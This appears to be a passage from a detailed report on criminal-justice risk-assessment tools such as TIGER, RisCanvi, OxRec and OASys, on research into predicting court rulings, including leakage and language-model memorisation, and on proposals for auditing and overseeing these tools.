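The state could reply that boards are bad at picking out the 60. The mid-Atlantic study gives this some support, because most of the bail judges in it did worse than their tool when they overrode it. But those judges knew little about each defendant, while a parole board can look at years of conduct in prison. The study also did not support a cut-off as strict as Louisiana's, since it compared judges with the tool at equal release rates.

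The law's author, Senator Patrick McMath, defended it on different grounds, saying that unrealistic petitions were crowding out the most deserving prisoners. ProPublica answered that the number of cases the board heard had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023. The drop weakens his argument but doesn't refute it, because a backlog can grow while a board hears fewer cases. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said that the governor's reforms would improve public safety.

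The best figures in the state's favour come from the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). About 23% of the people the board released returned to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. Some of the difference must come from the board choosing people it expects to do well. Everyone the state had tracked for five years by then had also left prison before the 2024 law, when the board could still release a man like Allen, so the figures are better evidence for the old system than for the new one.

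After the law took effect, the number of people paroled fell from 32 a month in 2023 to six. The risk score explains only part of the fall, because the law also requires a unanimous vote and a longer clean record, and Landry had appointed five new members to the seven-member board. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, or about 16 a month. Even if all of those hearings would have ended in parole, they would account for less than two-thirds of the fall. This estimate leaves out people who never got a hearing date.

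Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks the law may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime, because the chance of parole was traditionally part of the sentence. The rule was still keeping people from going before the board in the 2025 fiscal year, when the board started an initiative for prisoners whose scores had made them ineligible.

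### RisCanvi in Catalonia

Catalonia has used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. The score is legally advisory but can influence whether they get parole. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* describes the first adversarial audit of such a system in Europe, in which the auditors tried to work out from the outside how the tool behaved. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps of the Catalan justice department confirmed that nobody had audited the tool externally in its first eleven years. The department also had no figures on how well it worked for women or foreigners. Camps explained that RisCanvi was meant to manage individual risk, not to study groups. That is a poor reason, because checking whether a 30% risk is right for a foreign prisoner requires seeing what happened to many foreign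 prisoners with that score.

El Periódico (2021) reported that a team under Carlos Castillo at Pompeu Fabra University was studying RisCanvi and that no sign of bias had appeared so far. Gemma Galdón, the founder of Eticas, told the same newspaper that the tool could overestimate the danger from some prisoners, who tended to come from disadvantaged groups, and so help keep them in prison.

Eticas based its audit on data from 2015. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, a psychologist who helped develop RisCanvi, objected that the tool had changed a great deal since then. From 2016 it made separate predictions for different kinds of incident, such as self-harm and violence against other prisoners, and he believed this led to fewer false alarms. The objection is fair, but it doesn't address whether the tool treated people properly in its first seven years.

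The data company Dribia had better access for its audit, *Informe Tiresias* (Dribia, 2024), which is in the Catalan justice department's repository. According to Euronews (2024), Dribia used the department's data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But it also found that RisCanvi failed to identify prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend.

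The effect of these errors depends on how often prison staff correct them. Eticas wrote that a team of professionals usually modifies or refines the result, and considered this a strength because European data protection law calls for human judgement in such decisions. But "refining" could mean anything from adding a comment to changing a high rating to a low one, so it is unclear how often staff overrule the software.

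### A swapped formula in the Dutch probation service

The Netherlands has published a figure for agreement between probation staff and a risk tool, OxRec, and evidence that the tool was wrong. OxRec estimates the chance of any reoffending, and of violent reoffending, within two years. Dutch probation officers must complete it for every suspect or convicted person they advise on. They did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software puts the percentage and the category (low, medium or high) into a report that goes to prosecutors and judges. The officer then gives an overall judgement, which may differ from OxRec's result.

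In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid (the Dutch justice inspectorate) presented the results of a ten-month investigation in 2025. Inspectors read the software's code and found three mistakes that had been there since the service began using OxRec in 2018:

- The formulas for prisoners and for people outside prison were the wrong way round, which made prisoners' risks look too low and everyone else's too high.
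- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. Because of the swap, this gave them the formula they should have had.
- The weight for drug problems in the general formula was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so people with those problems scored too low.

The inspectors estimated the effect by running the software's version and the intended version on every possible combination of answers. For general reoffending, the category was wrong in 21% of combinations, too low in 14% and too high in 7%. For violence, it was wrong in 6%. Some combinations are more common than others in a real caseload, so the share of people with a wrong category could be larger or smaller. If most of those people were outside prison, overestimates may have been more common than in the simulation.

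Even with correct code, OxRec would have had problems. Its weights come from Swedish prisoners of 2001 to 2009, and the Dutch service also applied them to suspects and people on probation. A study in the Netherlands found an AUC of 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and showed that the predicted risks were too high. The developers responded by lowering everyone's predicted risk in the same way. This corrects the average, but the formula will still be inaccurate if drug use or unemployment matters more or less in the Netherlands than in Sweden at that time.

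The service had also changed the questions, and 11 of the 13 definitions differed from the Swedish ones. For example, Sweden counted a person as employed if he had at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and caring for children.

The tool also left out two other questions, on migration background and severe mental illness. The service removed migration background because using it would have breached the Dutch constitution, and instead gave every person 30.75% of that item's weight, the share of Swedish prisoners who had such a background. The software scored everyone as not having a severe mental illness, so a person with psychosis got a score that was too low. The whole formula should have been refitted without these items, because each weight depends on the others.

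Removing migration background may not have removed its influence. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck warned that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service replied that it asked no question about ethnicity, and the responsible minister said the score reflected social and economic status. Neither reply addresses whether the score correlates with ethnicity. The Dutch human rights institute lists neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality and allows them only under strict conditions, such as proof that they substantially improve predictions. That is hard to prove for neighbourhood, which the service had said changed the result by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectors did not measure whether OxRec discriminated in practice, and the service had not tried to find out.

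Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's category in 78% of cases. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid could not tell whether they had deferred to it or would have reached the same view alone. There were reasons to suspect some deference. Officers heard in a training podcast that their own judgement was about as reliable as a coin toss. They saw the score immediately before entering their own judgement, and in interviews with five officers, some said that OxRec could settle a doubtful case. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, but they could not see the weights, so they did not know which answers had produced a high rating.

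The inspectors also looked at three tools for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. They found no coding mistakes, but only one of the three, Static-99R, had been tested on Dutch offenders, using data from 1995 to 2002. The label "high" also starts at a lower risk on Static-99R (19.6%) than on OxRec (50% for general reoffending and 30% for violence). For the sexual offence tools, officers saw only the label, so they could easily have taken it to mean a much greater risk.

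The inspectorate warned the service in July 2025, and the service swapped the two formulas back that autumn. It stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In its reply to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid said that officers would rely on their structured interviews and have a colleague check their advice. The ministry wants to bring OxRec back after a full check of the software and a study of the two suspected proxies, and it expected to report on progress in autumn 2026. It blamed the wrong categories on faulty software alone, but the inspectors' simulation also included problems of method, so undoing the swap may not correct all of the 21%.

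### OASys in England and Wales

Prison and probation staff in England and Wales assess people with OASys, a long questionnaire that includes several statistical predictors. According to Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily*, the basic predictor gives a percentage chance of any proven reoffending within one year and within two years. Two others, for general and for violent reoffending, combine that percentage with staff's answers about matters such as housing, drug misuse, temper and attitudes. A mistake in the basic predictor would therefore carry over into the others. The people who manage a sentence or decide on release use the scores, but the scores alone do not determine their decisions.

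The Ministry of Justice builds these predictors and is also the main body that tests them. It has tested them on a group from the second half of 2018, with separate results for subgroups of the population. Its tests cover calibration as well as ranking, which few validation studies do. However, a two-year follow-up from late 2018 extends into the pandemic, when courts slowed down, so it may miss offences that would normally have led to a conviction.

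The testing has had some effect. The Ministry of Justice said in reply to a freedom of information request that it had updated its predictor of sexual reoffending after a revalidation. It is also building a replacement for OASys called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths. The project had reached the contract award stage in August 2026, according to D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026), which reproduces the official notice. A predictor fitted to answers from the old questionnaire may not work with answers from the new one, which is the problem the Dutch service ran into.

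### How the faults compare

| Tool | Effect of the score | Main faults found | Latest documented position |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | Binding on the rate of time credits | Coding errors; different accuracy by race | Corrected version in use since April 2022; racial gaps remained in the August 2024 review |
| TIGER | Binding on access to a parole hearing | A treatment tool used to exclude people | Still excluding people in fiscal year 2025 |
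| RisCanvi | Advisory | Missed the risk among some violent young prisoners | External audit published in January 2024 |
| OxRec | Advisory | Coding errors; old Swedish data; changed questions; suspected proxies | Paused in February 2026 |
| OASys | Advisory | Sexual reoffending predictor needed updating | Replacement at contract award stage in August 2026 |

The coding errors in PATTERN came to light about a year after the bureau started using it, and those in OxRec after seven years. US law required an annual review of PATTERN, while nobody in the Dutch service was responsible for checking OxRec regularly. The OxRec formula had been in a scientific journal since 2019, so anyone with a defendant's answers could have recalculated his score and noticed that the software's result was wrong, but apparently nobody did.

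Problems caused by old data or unfamiliar populations need a different check, in which the agency follows people it has scored and records what they do. The Canadian prison service lost the *Ewert* case because it had not done this for Indigenous prisoners. By the time of the inspection, the Dutch service had seven years of its own records and could have used them to refit OxRec. Even a tool built for the right population can be inaccurate for part of it, as PATTERN is for Native Americans. They make up only about 4% of the people in the 2024 review, so a formula that fits the other 96% well will look accurate overall.

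Louisiana's TIGER could predict well and still be unsuitable for deciding who may ask for parole, because its inputs leave out most of what a parole board exists to consider. Reading the code or following up prisoners would not reveal this problem, and the remedy is a change in the law. In the Dutch case, the use of OxRec was unclear rather than plainly wrong, since official guidance called it a support while the training encouraged officers to adjust their judgement towards it.

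An error in a binding score does more damage than one in an advisory score, but its effects are easier to trace. If Louisiana found a mistake in TIGER, it could recalculate the scores and list everyone who had been wrongly denied a hearing. The Dutch ministry says it cannot work out which probation advice, let alone which sentences, would have been different with a correct OxRec score, because nobody can tell how much weight each officer gave it.

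## Predicting how courts will rule, from 2016 to current language models

Outcome prediction means forecasting how a court will rule, whereas PATTERN, OxRec and the other tools described so far predict what a person will do. Researchers have attempted it since at least the 1960s. A model counts as accurate when its prediction matches the ruling, even if the court was wrong. Suppose a tribunal wrongly rejects 20 of every 100 claims and decides the rest correctly. A model that predicted every ruling, including the 20 mistakes, would score 100%, while one that always gave the correct legal answer would score 80%.

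A claimant deciding whether to settle needs the first model, while a judge deciding how to rule needs the second. However, it is impossible to tell from past rulings alone which 20 were wrong.

### Two founding studies

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, tried to predict its rulings from the words of its published judgments. They collected 584 cases about torture and degrading treatment, fair trials, or private and family life. For each right, they chose equal numbers of cases with and without a violation, so guessing would be right half the time.

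They counted the 2,000 most common phrases of up to four words and grouped related phrases into 30 topics. They then trained a support vector machine, which weights each phrase or topic to find the boundary that best separates the two outcomes. The best version used the topics and the section describing the circumstances of the case, and was right on 79% of the cases held back from training.

The circumstances alone gave 76% accuracy, while the section on the law gave 62%. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no separate law section. The researchers explain that these were complaints the Court found inadmissible, which counted as non-violations. Only 292 cases in the sample were non-violations, however, so at least 68 cases with a violation must also have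 lacked the section. The 62% may therefore partly reflect how the researchers extracted the text.

The sample also leaves out most applications to the Court. In 2015 the Court issued 891 judgments on the merits and turned away about 83,700 applications before that stage. A model trained on judgments therefore gives a new applicant little information about the most likely outcome, which is early rejection.

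In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) predicted whether the US Supreme Court would reverse the decisions it reviewed. They used a database in which experts had coded each case by features such as the parties, the legal issue, the court it came from and the political direction of the lower court's decision. They added each justice's voting history but used no text. To predict each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained a random forest only on earlier terms.

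The model correctly predicted 70.2% of some 28,000 cases and 71.9% of more than 240,000 individual votes. (The paper's breakdown of the votes implies a figure closer to 70% for votes.) A simple rule, guessing whichever result had been more common over the previous ten years, was correct for 67.5% of cases and 66.2% of votes, so the model added less than three percentage points on cases. Katz and colleagues had chosen the ten-year window with hindsight, which made the rule harder to beat. But their model did less well against simple rules under Chief Justice John Roberts, who took office in 2005. The Court reversed in 63% of cases in the most recent 35 terms, so always guessing "reverse" would have done fairly well.

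This test is much more realistic than the European one because the model trains only on past data. It is still imperfect because one input is the time between oral argument and decision, which isn't fully known until the court rules. Katz and colleagues point out that a user could update the forecast as the days pass. A forecast made on the day of the argument would use less information and would probably be less accurate.

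### When the input gives away the answer

Leakage means building or testing a model with information that would not yet exist when someone had to make a real prediction. Published judgments contain a lot of such information, even after a researcher removes the verdict. Suppose a woman says her employer dismissed her because she was pregnant, and the employer says she was often late. Before the hearing, both accounts are allegations. If the tribunal rejects her claim, the facts section of its judgment may state that she was late four times and ignored two warnings. A model that predicts a loss from this text has learned how tribunals describe the facts when they rule against someone.

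Aletras and colleagues knew about the problem and replied that the European Court usually relies on facts that national courts have already established, with the parties mostly arguing about what those facts mean in law. They used the judgments as a stand-in for the original applications, which they could not get, and asked for more evidence that the two were similar enough.

Later work weakened the 2016 result. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, report that the 2016 inputs contained some of the Court's arguments, which mentioned the outcome. Researchers who tried to reproduce the 79% did not have the case numbers and got consistently lower scores with the same methods. After Medvedeva and colleagues removed the arguments and added more cases, their model averaged 75% across nine articles of the Convention. When they trained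 it on older cases and tested it on later ones, the average fell to between 58% and 68%.

*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) separates three tasks that researchers had all been calling prediction. *Identification* means finding the verdict in a text that contains it. *Categorisation* means sorting judgments by outcome after removing the verdict but keeping other text that the court wrote after the decision. *Forecasting* means predicting the outcome using only material from before the decision. Identification and categorisation can help someone search or study an archive, but only forecasting helps a person with a pending case.

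Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues measured how much harder forecasting is. When the European Court takes an application seriously, it often sends the government a summary of the applicant's account with questions to answer, usually years before the judgment. The researchers trained three kinds of model on these summaries and, separately, on the facts sections of the judgments in the same cases. The table shows the range of the three models' F1 scores, each averaged over the two outcomes. An F1 score combines how often a model is right when it predicts an outcome with the share of cases with that outcome that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

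| Year of judgment | Using facts from the judgment | Using the earlier summary |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75–0.82 | 0.58–0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78–0.84 | 0.64–0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78–0.86 | 0.64–0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79–0.92 | 0.60–0.65 |
| 2020 | 0.56–0.62 | 0.57–0.61 |

In 2019 the best forecasting model was right in 67% of cases, while always predicting a violation would have been right in 58%. In 2020 the best model was right in 65%, slightly below the 67% from always predicting a violation. The researchers could not find a reason why the models that used the text of the judgments did so badly in 2020.

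Leakage may not account for the whole gap in the other years. Some of the drop may come from missing relevant information, because the early summary gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and the Court's own investigation. Length did not explain the gap, since shortening the facts sections to match the summaries made little difference. Whether the cause is leakage or missing information hardly matters to an applicant, because the judgment's fuller account does not exist yet.

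Most research in this field has not attempted to forecast rulings. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers presented as predicting court decisions and found only 12 that used data suitable for forecasting. Seven of the 12 used text. Accuracy across the 12 ranged from 56% to 79%, whereas papers using unsuitable data reported as much as 99%.

### What the large Chinese datasets measure

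China accounts for 78 of those 171 papers, more than any other country, because its courts have published millions of judgments. Many researchers use CAIL2018, a collection of more than two million criminal cases. A model is given the court's description of the facts and predicts the relevant article of the criminal code, the charge and the length of the prison term.

This is mostly categorisation. The prosecutor names the charge before the trial, so a defendant rarely needs a model to guess it. A forecast of the prison term would be more useful, but the input may already include the court's findings on disputed facts, such as how much money the defendant stole. Medvedeva and McBride conclude that a high score on such a benchmark is no reason to expect a model to forecast future judgments well. The score may still be informative for software that finds similar cases in an archive, which is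 one way Chinese courts use this technology.

### How much do the giveaways matter?

Researchers can rarely get the documents that parties file. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether removing the phrases that reveal the outcome makes judgments a usable substitute. The study used 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal. Language models extracted a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts from each judgment. The models being tested then used these to predict a win, a loss or some other result.

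The best model, which weighed three-word phrases, had an average F1 score of 0.62. Two PhD students specialising in employment law scored about 0.51 using the same summaries. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, scored 0.47 when given no examples and 0.54 when given five. The team also used DeepSeek version 3.1 to prepare the data.

The team then used DeepSeek to pick out phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to". It flagged 200 of the 5,000 phrases in the model.

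| What the phrase model used | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 0.623 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 0.561 |
| All phrases in training, suspect ones hidden in the test | 0.609 |
| No suspect phrases in training or test | 0.616 |

The 200 phrases alone were enough to beat the PhD students, yet removing them barely reduced performance. Watson and colleagues infer that models use giveaways when available but can otherwise draw on genuine signals.

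The list of phrases is too rough to establish this. A law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with DeepSeek on only 53% of them. One suspect phrase, "unauthorised deduction from", is how a lawyer would describe a claim for unpaid wages before any hearing. The 200 suspect phrases therefore include some fair evidence, and the other 4,800 may include more phrases that give away the outcome. A summary can also give away the outcome through its choice of facts, even if it contains no suspicious phrase. The experiment gives good reason to distrust the comparison with the PhD students, but it doesn't show how well the model would predict outcomes from a claim form.

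### Newer language models and the cases they remember

There is little evidence on whether current language models, which can read a whole case file, forecast rulings much better than a count of phrases does, and most of it concerns models that companies have since replaced. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested nine models on French decisions from 2020 to 2026. The models read the facts sections and chose among seven possible outcomes, the most common of which made up 32% of the sample. Seven of the models, including Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, were right between 30% and 41% of the time.

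Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did best on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but scored only 0.31. Ovcharov, who works for a legal technology company, had turned off the model's extended reasoning so that all nine models would answer under similar conditions. The test included no models from OpenAI or Google. The task would be hard for anyone, because most of the decisions came from the Cour de cassation, which reviews points of law, and the models saw the facts without the legal arguments. No lawyers attempted the same task, so the scores can't be compared with human performance.

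In some other tests, the input contained the answer. Ovcharov also asked models to identify the form of a Dutch court document. A text search for the names of the possible forms, without a model, was right 96% of the time. When Ovcharov masked those names, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, about the same as guessing. The French outcome test does not have this defect, because the same kind of search did no better there than always naming the most common outcome.

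Language models add another kind of leakage, because their training data may include the judgment itself, news reports about it or later cases that cite it. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) tested for this with CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about US court opinions. A model normally reads a passage that cites an earlier case, then picks that case's holding (the legal rule it established) from five options. When given only the citation, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash still chose correctly 74.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing, a rate it could only have reached by drawing on its training data.

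Models do not always need to recognise a case to answer questions about it. When researchers replaced the case names in the passages with invented ones, scores for a group of models built for making decisions fell by between 0.5 and 2.2 percentage points. This is reassuring for questions that can be answered from the passage, but less so for outcome prediction, where a model could recall the ruling instead of predicting it. Distinctive facts could identify a case even without the names.

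Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting forecasts for pending cases and waiting for the courts to decide them. That takes years in Strasbourg but only months in many employment disputes. Testing a model on judgments published after its training ended would be quicker, but the text would still contain clues to the outcome. Neither the tribunal study nor the French one limited its test to such judgments.

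### Giving a model and a judge the same case

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested how a language model would decide a case, not whether it could predict a judge's decision. They repeated an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges considered a fictional war crimes appeal. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or departed from it.

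GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. The judges had been moved by sympathy, although the law treated it as irrelevant. The University of Chicago Law School page *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* quotes a columnist who thought this difference could reveal either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Whether someone prefers GPT-4o's answers will depend on whether they want courts to apply rules evenly or to soften a rule when it works badly.

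Posner and Saran take the second view in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), writing that AI should support judges without trying to replicate them. The experiment alone can't settle the matter, because it used one fictional case, with about eight judges for each version. GPT-4o is also now an old model, so the experiment, like the trial of Llama 3 on Dane County's bail cases, is poor evidence about current systems.

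The result shows a tension between predicting judges and improving on them. If judges respond to sympathy, a model that ignores it will predict their rulings badly. Developers could improve its forecasts by training it to take sympathy into account, but its decisions would then be subject to the same influence that made the judges appear to follow the law less closely than the model did.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges', but repeated answers from a few models should vary less than answers from 123 people with different careers and views. Neither case had a correct sentence, so the researchers used the judges' average as the benchmark, and accuracy in this study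 therefore means agreement with the judges.

### Alerts in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have gone further than most in giving judges such software. In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, such as when the rule on a point is unsettled. Some courts also use deviation alerts. In Jiangsu province, for example, a system compares a proposed sentence with those in similar past cases and flags any large difference.

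The aim is to treat similar cases alike, which courts don't always do. In Harris County, two magistrates who saw similar cases often made different bail decisions. An alert could catch a mistake or make a judge explain an unusual sentence. It could equally discourage a judge from departing from a bad practice, especially if a supervisor also sees the alert.

How often an alert is right depends on how often the judge and the model err, and on whether they err in the same cases. If judges err in 5% of 1,000 cases with two possible rulings, the model errs in 10%, and their errors are unrelated, the judge and the model will disagree in 140 cases. The judge will be wrong in 45 of these and right in 95, so about two-thirds of the alerts will flag correct decisions. A model trained on judges' rulings may also reproduce their mistakes, in which case it will give no alert in many of the cases where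 one would help most.

Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, accept that following predictions might reduce errors in the long run. They argue that this would require large technical advances and a legal system willing to put reducing total errors ahead of justice in individual cases. They think anything useful a judge learns about a particular case from a prediction tool will come from the explanation, not the prediction. A list of similar judgments fits that view better than a warning does, because the judge can read the judgments and decide whether the similarities matter. In December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court said that AI may only assist judges, who remain responsible for their decisions.

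### Products for lawyers and the public

The tools lawyers buy mostly provide statistics about courts. Lex Machina, which LexisNexis acquired in 2015, reports how often a US judge grants a particular kind of motion and how long cases take. The French company Predictice estimates the chances of success and the likely compensation. Two French appeal courts, in Rennes and Douai, tried Predictice in 2017, and the justice ministry concluded that it added nothing useful for their judges. A lawyer negotiating a settlement may still find a range of past awards useful.

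People without lawyers might gain the most from a good forecast. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* cites a 2017 US study in which 71% of low-income households had needed civil legal help in the past year and received inadequate help or none for 86% of their problems. But people without lawyers are also the least able to spot a bad prediction, and they would type in their own version of events. Medvedeva and McBride describe a public website, ADELE, that predicts the outcome of Italian and Bulgarian VAT disputes from claims that users enter. Its developers had neither trained nor tested it on claims written by users.

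Predictions can also change which cases courts decide. If lawyers turn away everyone a model predicts will lose, judges will see fewer unusual claims and have fewer chances to change the law. Later models will then train on a record with fewer unexpected rulings.

### France bans the profiling of judges

In 2016 Michaël Benesty, a French lawyer and programmer, helped create Supra Legem, a website that compared how often particular judges rejected appeals against deportation orders and showed that some did so far more often than others. Three years later France made this kind of comparison a crime, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison. Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices.

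France's Constitutional Council upheld the law that bans profiling judges, accepting the legislature's concern that profiles could lead people to pressure judges or choose a court strategically. The law generally left judges' names in published rulings, and it does not stop a company from predicting how a court will rule without profiling the judge.

Crude rankings can also be unfair. A judge who happens to receive weak appeals will reject more of them, and many French rulings come from panels that deliberate in secret, so the result may not reflect the view of any one member. Such data can easily mislead. In a test on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, a model given only the judges' surnames was right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The surnames help to reveal which country is accused, because the panel includes a judge from that country, and some countries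 violate the Convention more often than others. The model's accuracy may therefore not reflect the judges' own influence on the outcome.

The argument against the ban is that courts exercise public power, so the public should be able to examine how they use it. The studies of bail judges in New York and the mid-Atlantic city found serious mistakes by comparing individual judges who received similar cases. A French researcher who made the same comparison using judges' names would risk prosecution, even if the work were careful and the published results named nobody. The ban also leaves the information with insiders, because lawyers who often appear before a judge will learn that judge's habits anyway.

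The ban seems broader than its aims require. A law could restrict published rankings of named judges but still let researchers compare judges under confidentiality rules, like those the court in *Flores* used when it let an expert examine COMPAS.

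## Proposed ways to hold the tools to account, 2016 to 2026

Most proposals about risk scores would make the tools easier to examine, and some would stop courts from using them. In *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a 2018 statement from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 119 organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the NAACP, urged courts to release most people before trial without scoring anyone. They also set conditions for courts that kept using scores. Think tanks and law reform bodies have since proposed many similar conditions.

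### Disclosure of inputs, weights and data

Disclosure would let defendants find mistakes like the one Glenn Rodriguez suspected in his COMPAS score but could not prove. The signatories want the public to see a tool's inputs and weights, its cut-offs for low, medium and high risk, and the data behind it. They also want defence lawyers to see the facts that produced a client's score and have a chance to challenge them.

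Disclosure has helped researchers, but there is less evidence so far that it has helped defendants. Barenstein could find the mistake in ProPublica's sample because the reporters had put their data online. But publishing the OxRec formula did not expose the errors in the Dutch probation service's software. Someone still has to check the tool, which is easier if the formula is short enough to work through by hand.

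A public formula is no use to a defendant who never learns his score. The Intercept reported in 2020 that in some places officials did not give the score to the defendant's lawyer or read it out in court. Hannah Sassaman of the Media Mobilizing Project, a social justice organisation, tried to build a database of the tools in use across the United States, but courts turned down her requests for information.

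A public register would at least show which tools exist. The Law Commission of Ontario recommended one in October 2026, among 29 proposals summarised in its *Project Overview*. California's experience suggests that a register should not depend only on agencies' own reports. State officials there found that they were using six high-risk systems, a year after they had reported none, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026).

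### Local validation before and after adoption

A tool that works in one county can fail in another. Before adopting a tool, a county can validate it locally by calculating scores for people it released in the past and comparing them with what those people did after release. After adoption, it can repeat the test on new cases. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, by HRDAG, a group of human rights statisticians, warns that jurisdictions rarely validate tools locally.

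Good evidence shows that validation finds faults. In Pennington County, it showed that the score for missed court dates ranked Native American defendants in roughly the wrong order, a fault that a national average would have hidden. It is less clear how often counties change anything after a bad result.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signatories want validation at least once a year and ideally every quarter. In a small county, quarterly results would mostly reflect chance. Suppose a county releases 1,000 people a year, rates a fifth of them high risk, and 40% of this group have a new arrest. Each quarterly test would then cover only about 50 high-risk people, about 20 of them with a new arrest.

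| Test | People rated high risk | Likely range of the measured arrest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole year | 200 | 33% to 47% |
| One quarter | 50 | 26% to 54% |
| Whole year, a minority that makes up 10% of the group | 20 | 19% to 61% |

The last row matters most for fairness because a small county could use a tool for years before it had enough cases to see that the scores were wrong for a minority group. Counties could pool their records, but this would blur the local differences they are looking for. Validation before adoption also has the selective labels problem.

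A claim about accuracy is hard to interpret without a published validation. Michigan planned to start testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but their announcement does not explain how they calculated the figure, as Cartwright (2026) points out in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*. It could mean that 13 of every 100 people the new system rates as dangerous become violent, compared with 10 of every 100 under the old system, or that the share of correct ratings rises from 60% to 78%.

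### Independent audits

Validation compares scores with outcomes, so it can show that something is wrong without showing why. An auditor who can read the code, the case files and the training materials may find the cause. The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's swapped formulas this way, and the probation service stopped using the tool. Eticas had much less access when it examined RisCanvi, and one of the tool's developers could object that the audit's data were out of date.

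An audit has little effect if nobody has to act on it. The US Federal Bureau of Prisons kept using PATTERN's faulty weights for about 15 months after a review found errors. The 2018 signatories proposed a funded community board that, together with elected officials, could pause a tool. They also proposed withdrawing any pretrial tool whose use did not, by itself, reduce the number of people in jail, as confirmed by an independent audit.

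That is a demanding test. The PSA would probably fail it in Dane County, where the trial found no significant change in time spent in jail. Even where jail numbers fell, a county would need something close to a randomised trial to show that the tool caused the fall.

A task force of the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, would give the community less power. Its *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) recommends an advisory committee that can raise concerns and suggest changes, but the head of the agency decides whether to go ahead.

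### Impact assessment before purchase

Unlike the other checks, an impact assessment is done before a court has chosen a tool, when officials can still decide that they don't need one. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) argues that too many state leaders skip this step, accepting claims about AI's benefits and going straight to how they will use it.

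Under the task force's framework, an agency would first describe the problem in measurable terms, then explain how the tool would solve it and why something simpler would not. It would also compare the tool with the best alternative use of the same money. In a county where many people miss court, that alternative might be text message reminders or help with transport.

The question is worth asking because cash bail itself seems to have made little difference in Dane County. But the county learned this only by running an experiment, so an assessment on paper would probably have missed it.

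The task force recommends a new assessment whenever an agency puts a system to a new use. Such an assessment might have identified the problem in Louisiana, where a tool built to direct prisoners to treatment is now used to determine who can ask for parole. But legislators made that change, and they could have ignored an agency's objections.

Nobody appears to have tested whether agencies that write such assessments make better decisions. An agency that already wants a tool has a reason to write a favourable assessment. A general form may also contain the wrong questions, because a points table with nine factors needs different checks from software that recognises faces. RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that people often govern very different AI tools as if they were one category.

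### Human review

Almost every proposal leaves the final decision to a person, in the hope that a judge will notice when a score is wrong or leaves out something important. Under the task force's definition, oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has relevant information, enough time, training and the authority to override the tool, and documents the decision and answers for it. Kentucky's judges usually decided on bail within minutes over the phone, so they would have struggled to meet this standard.

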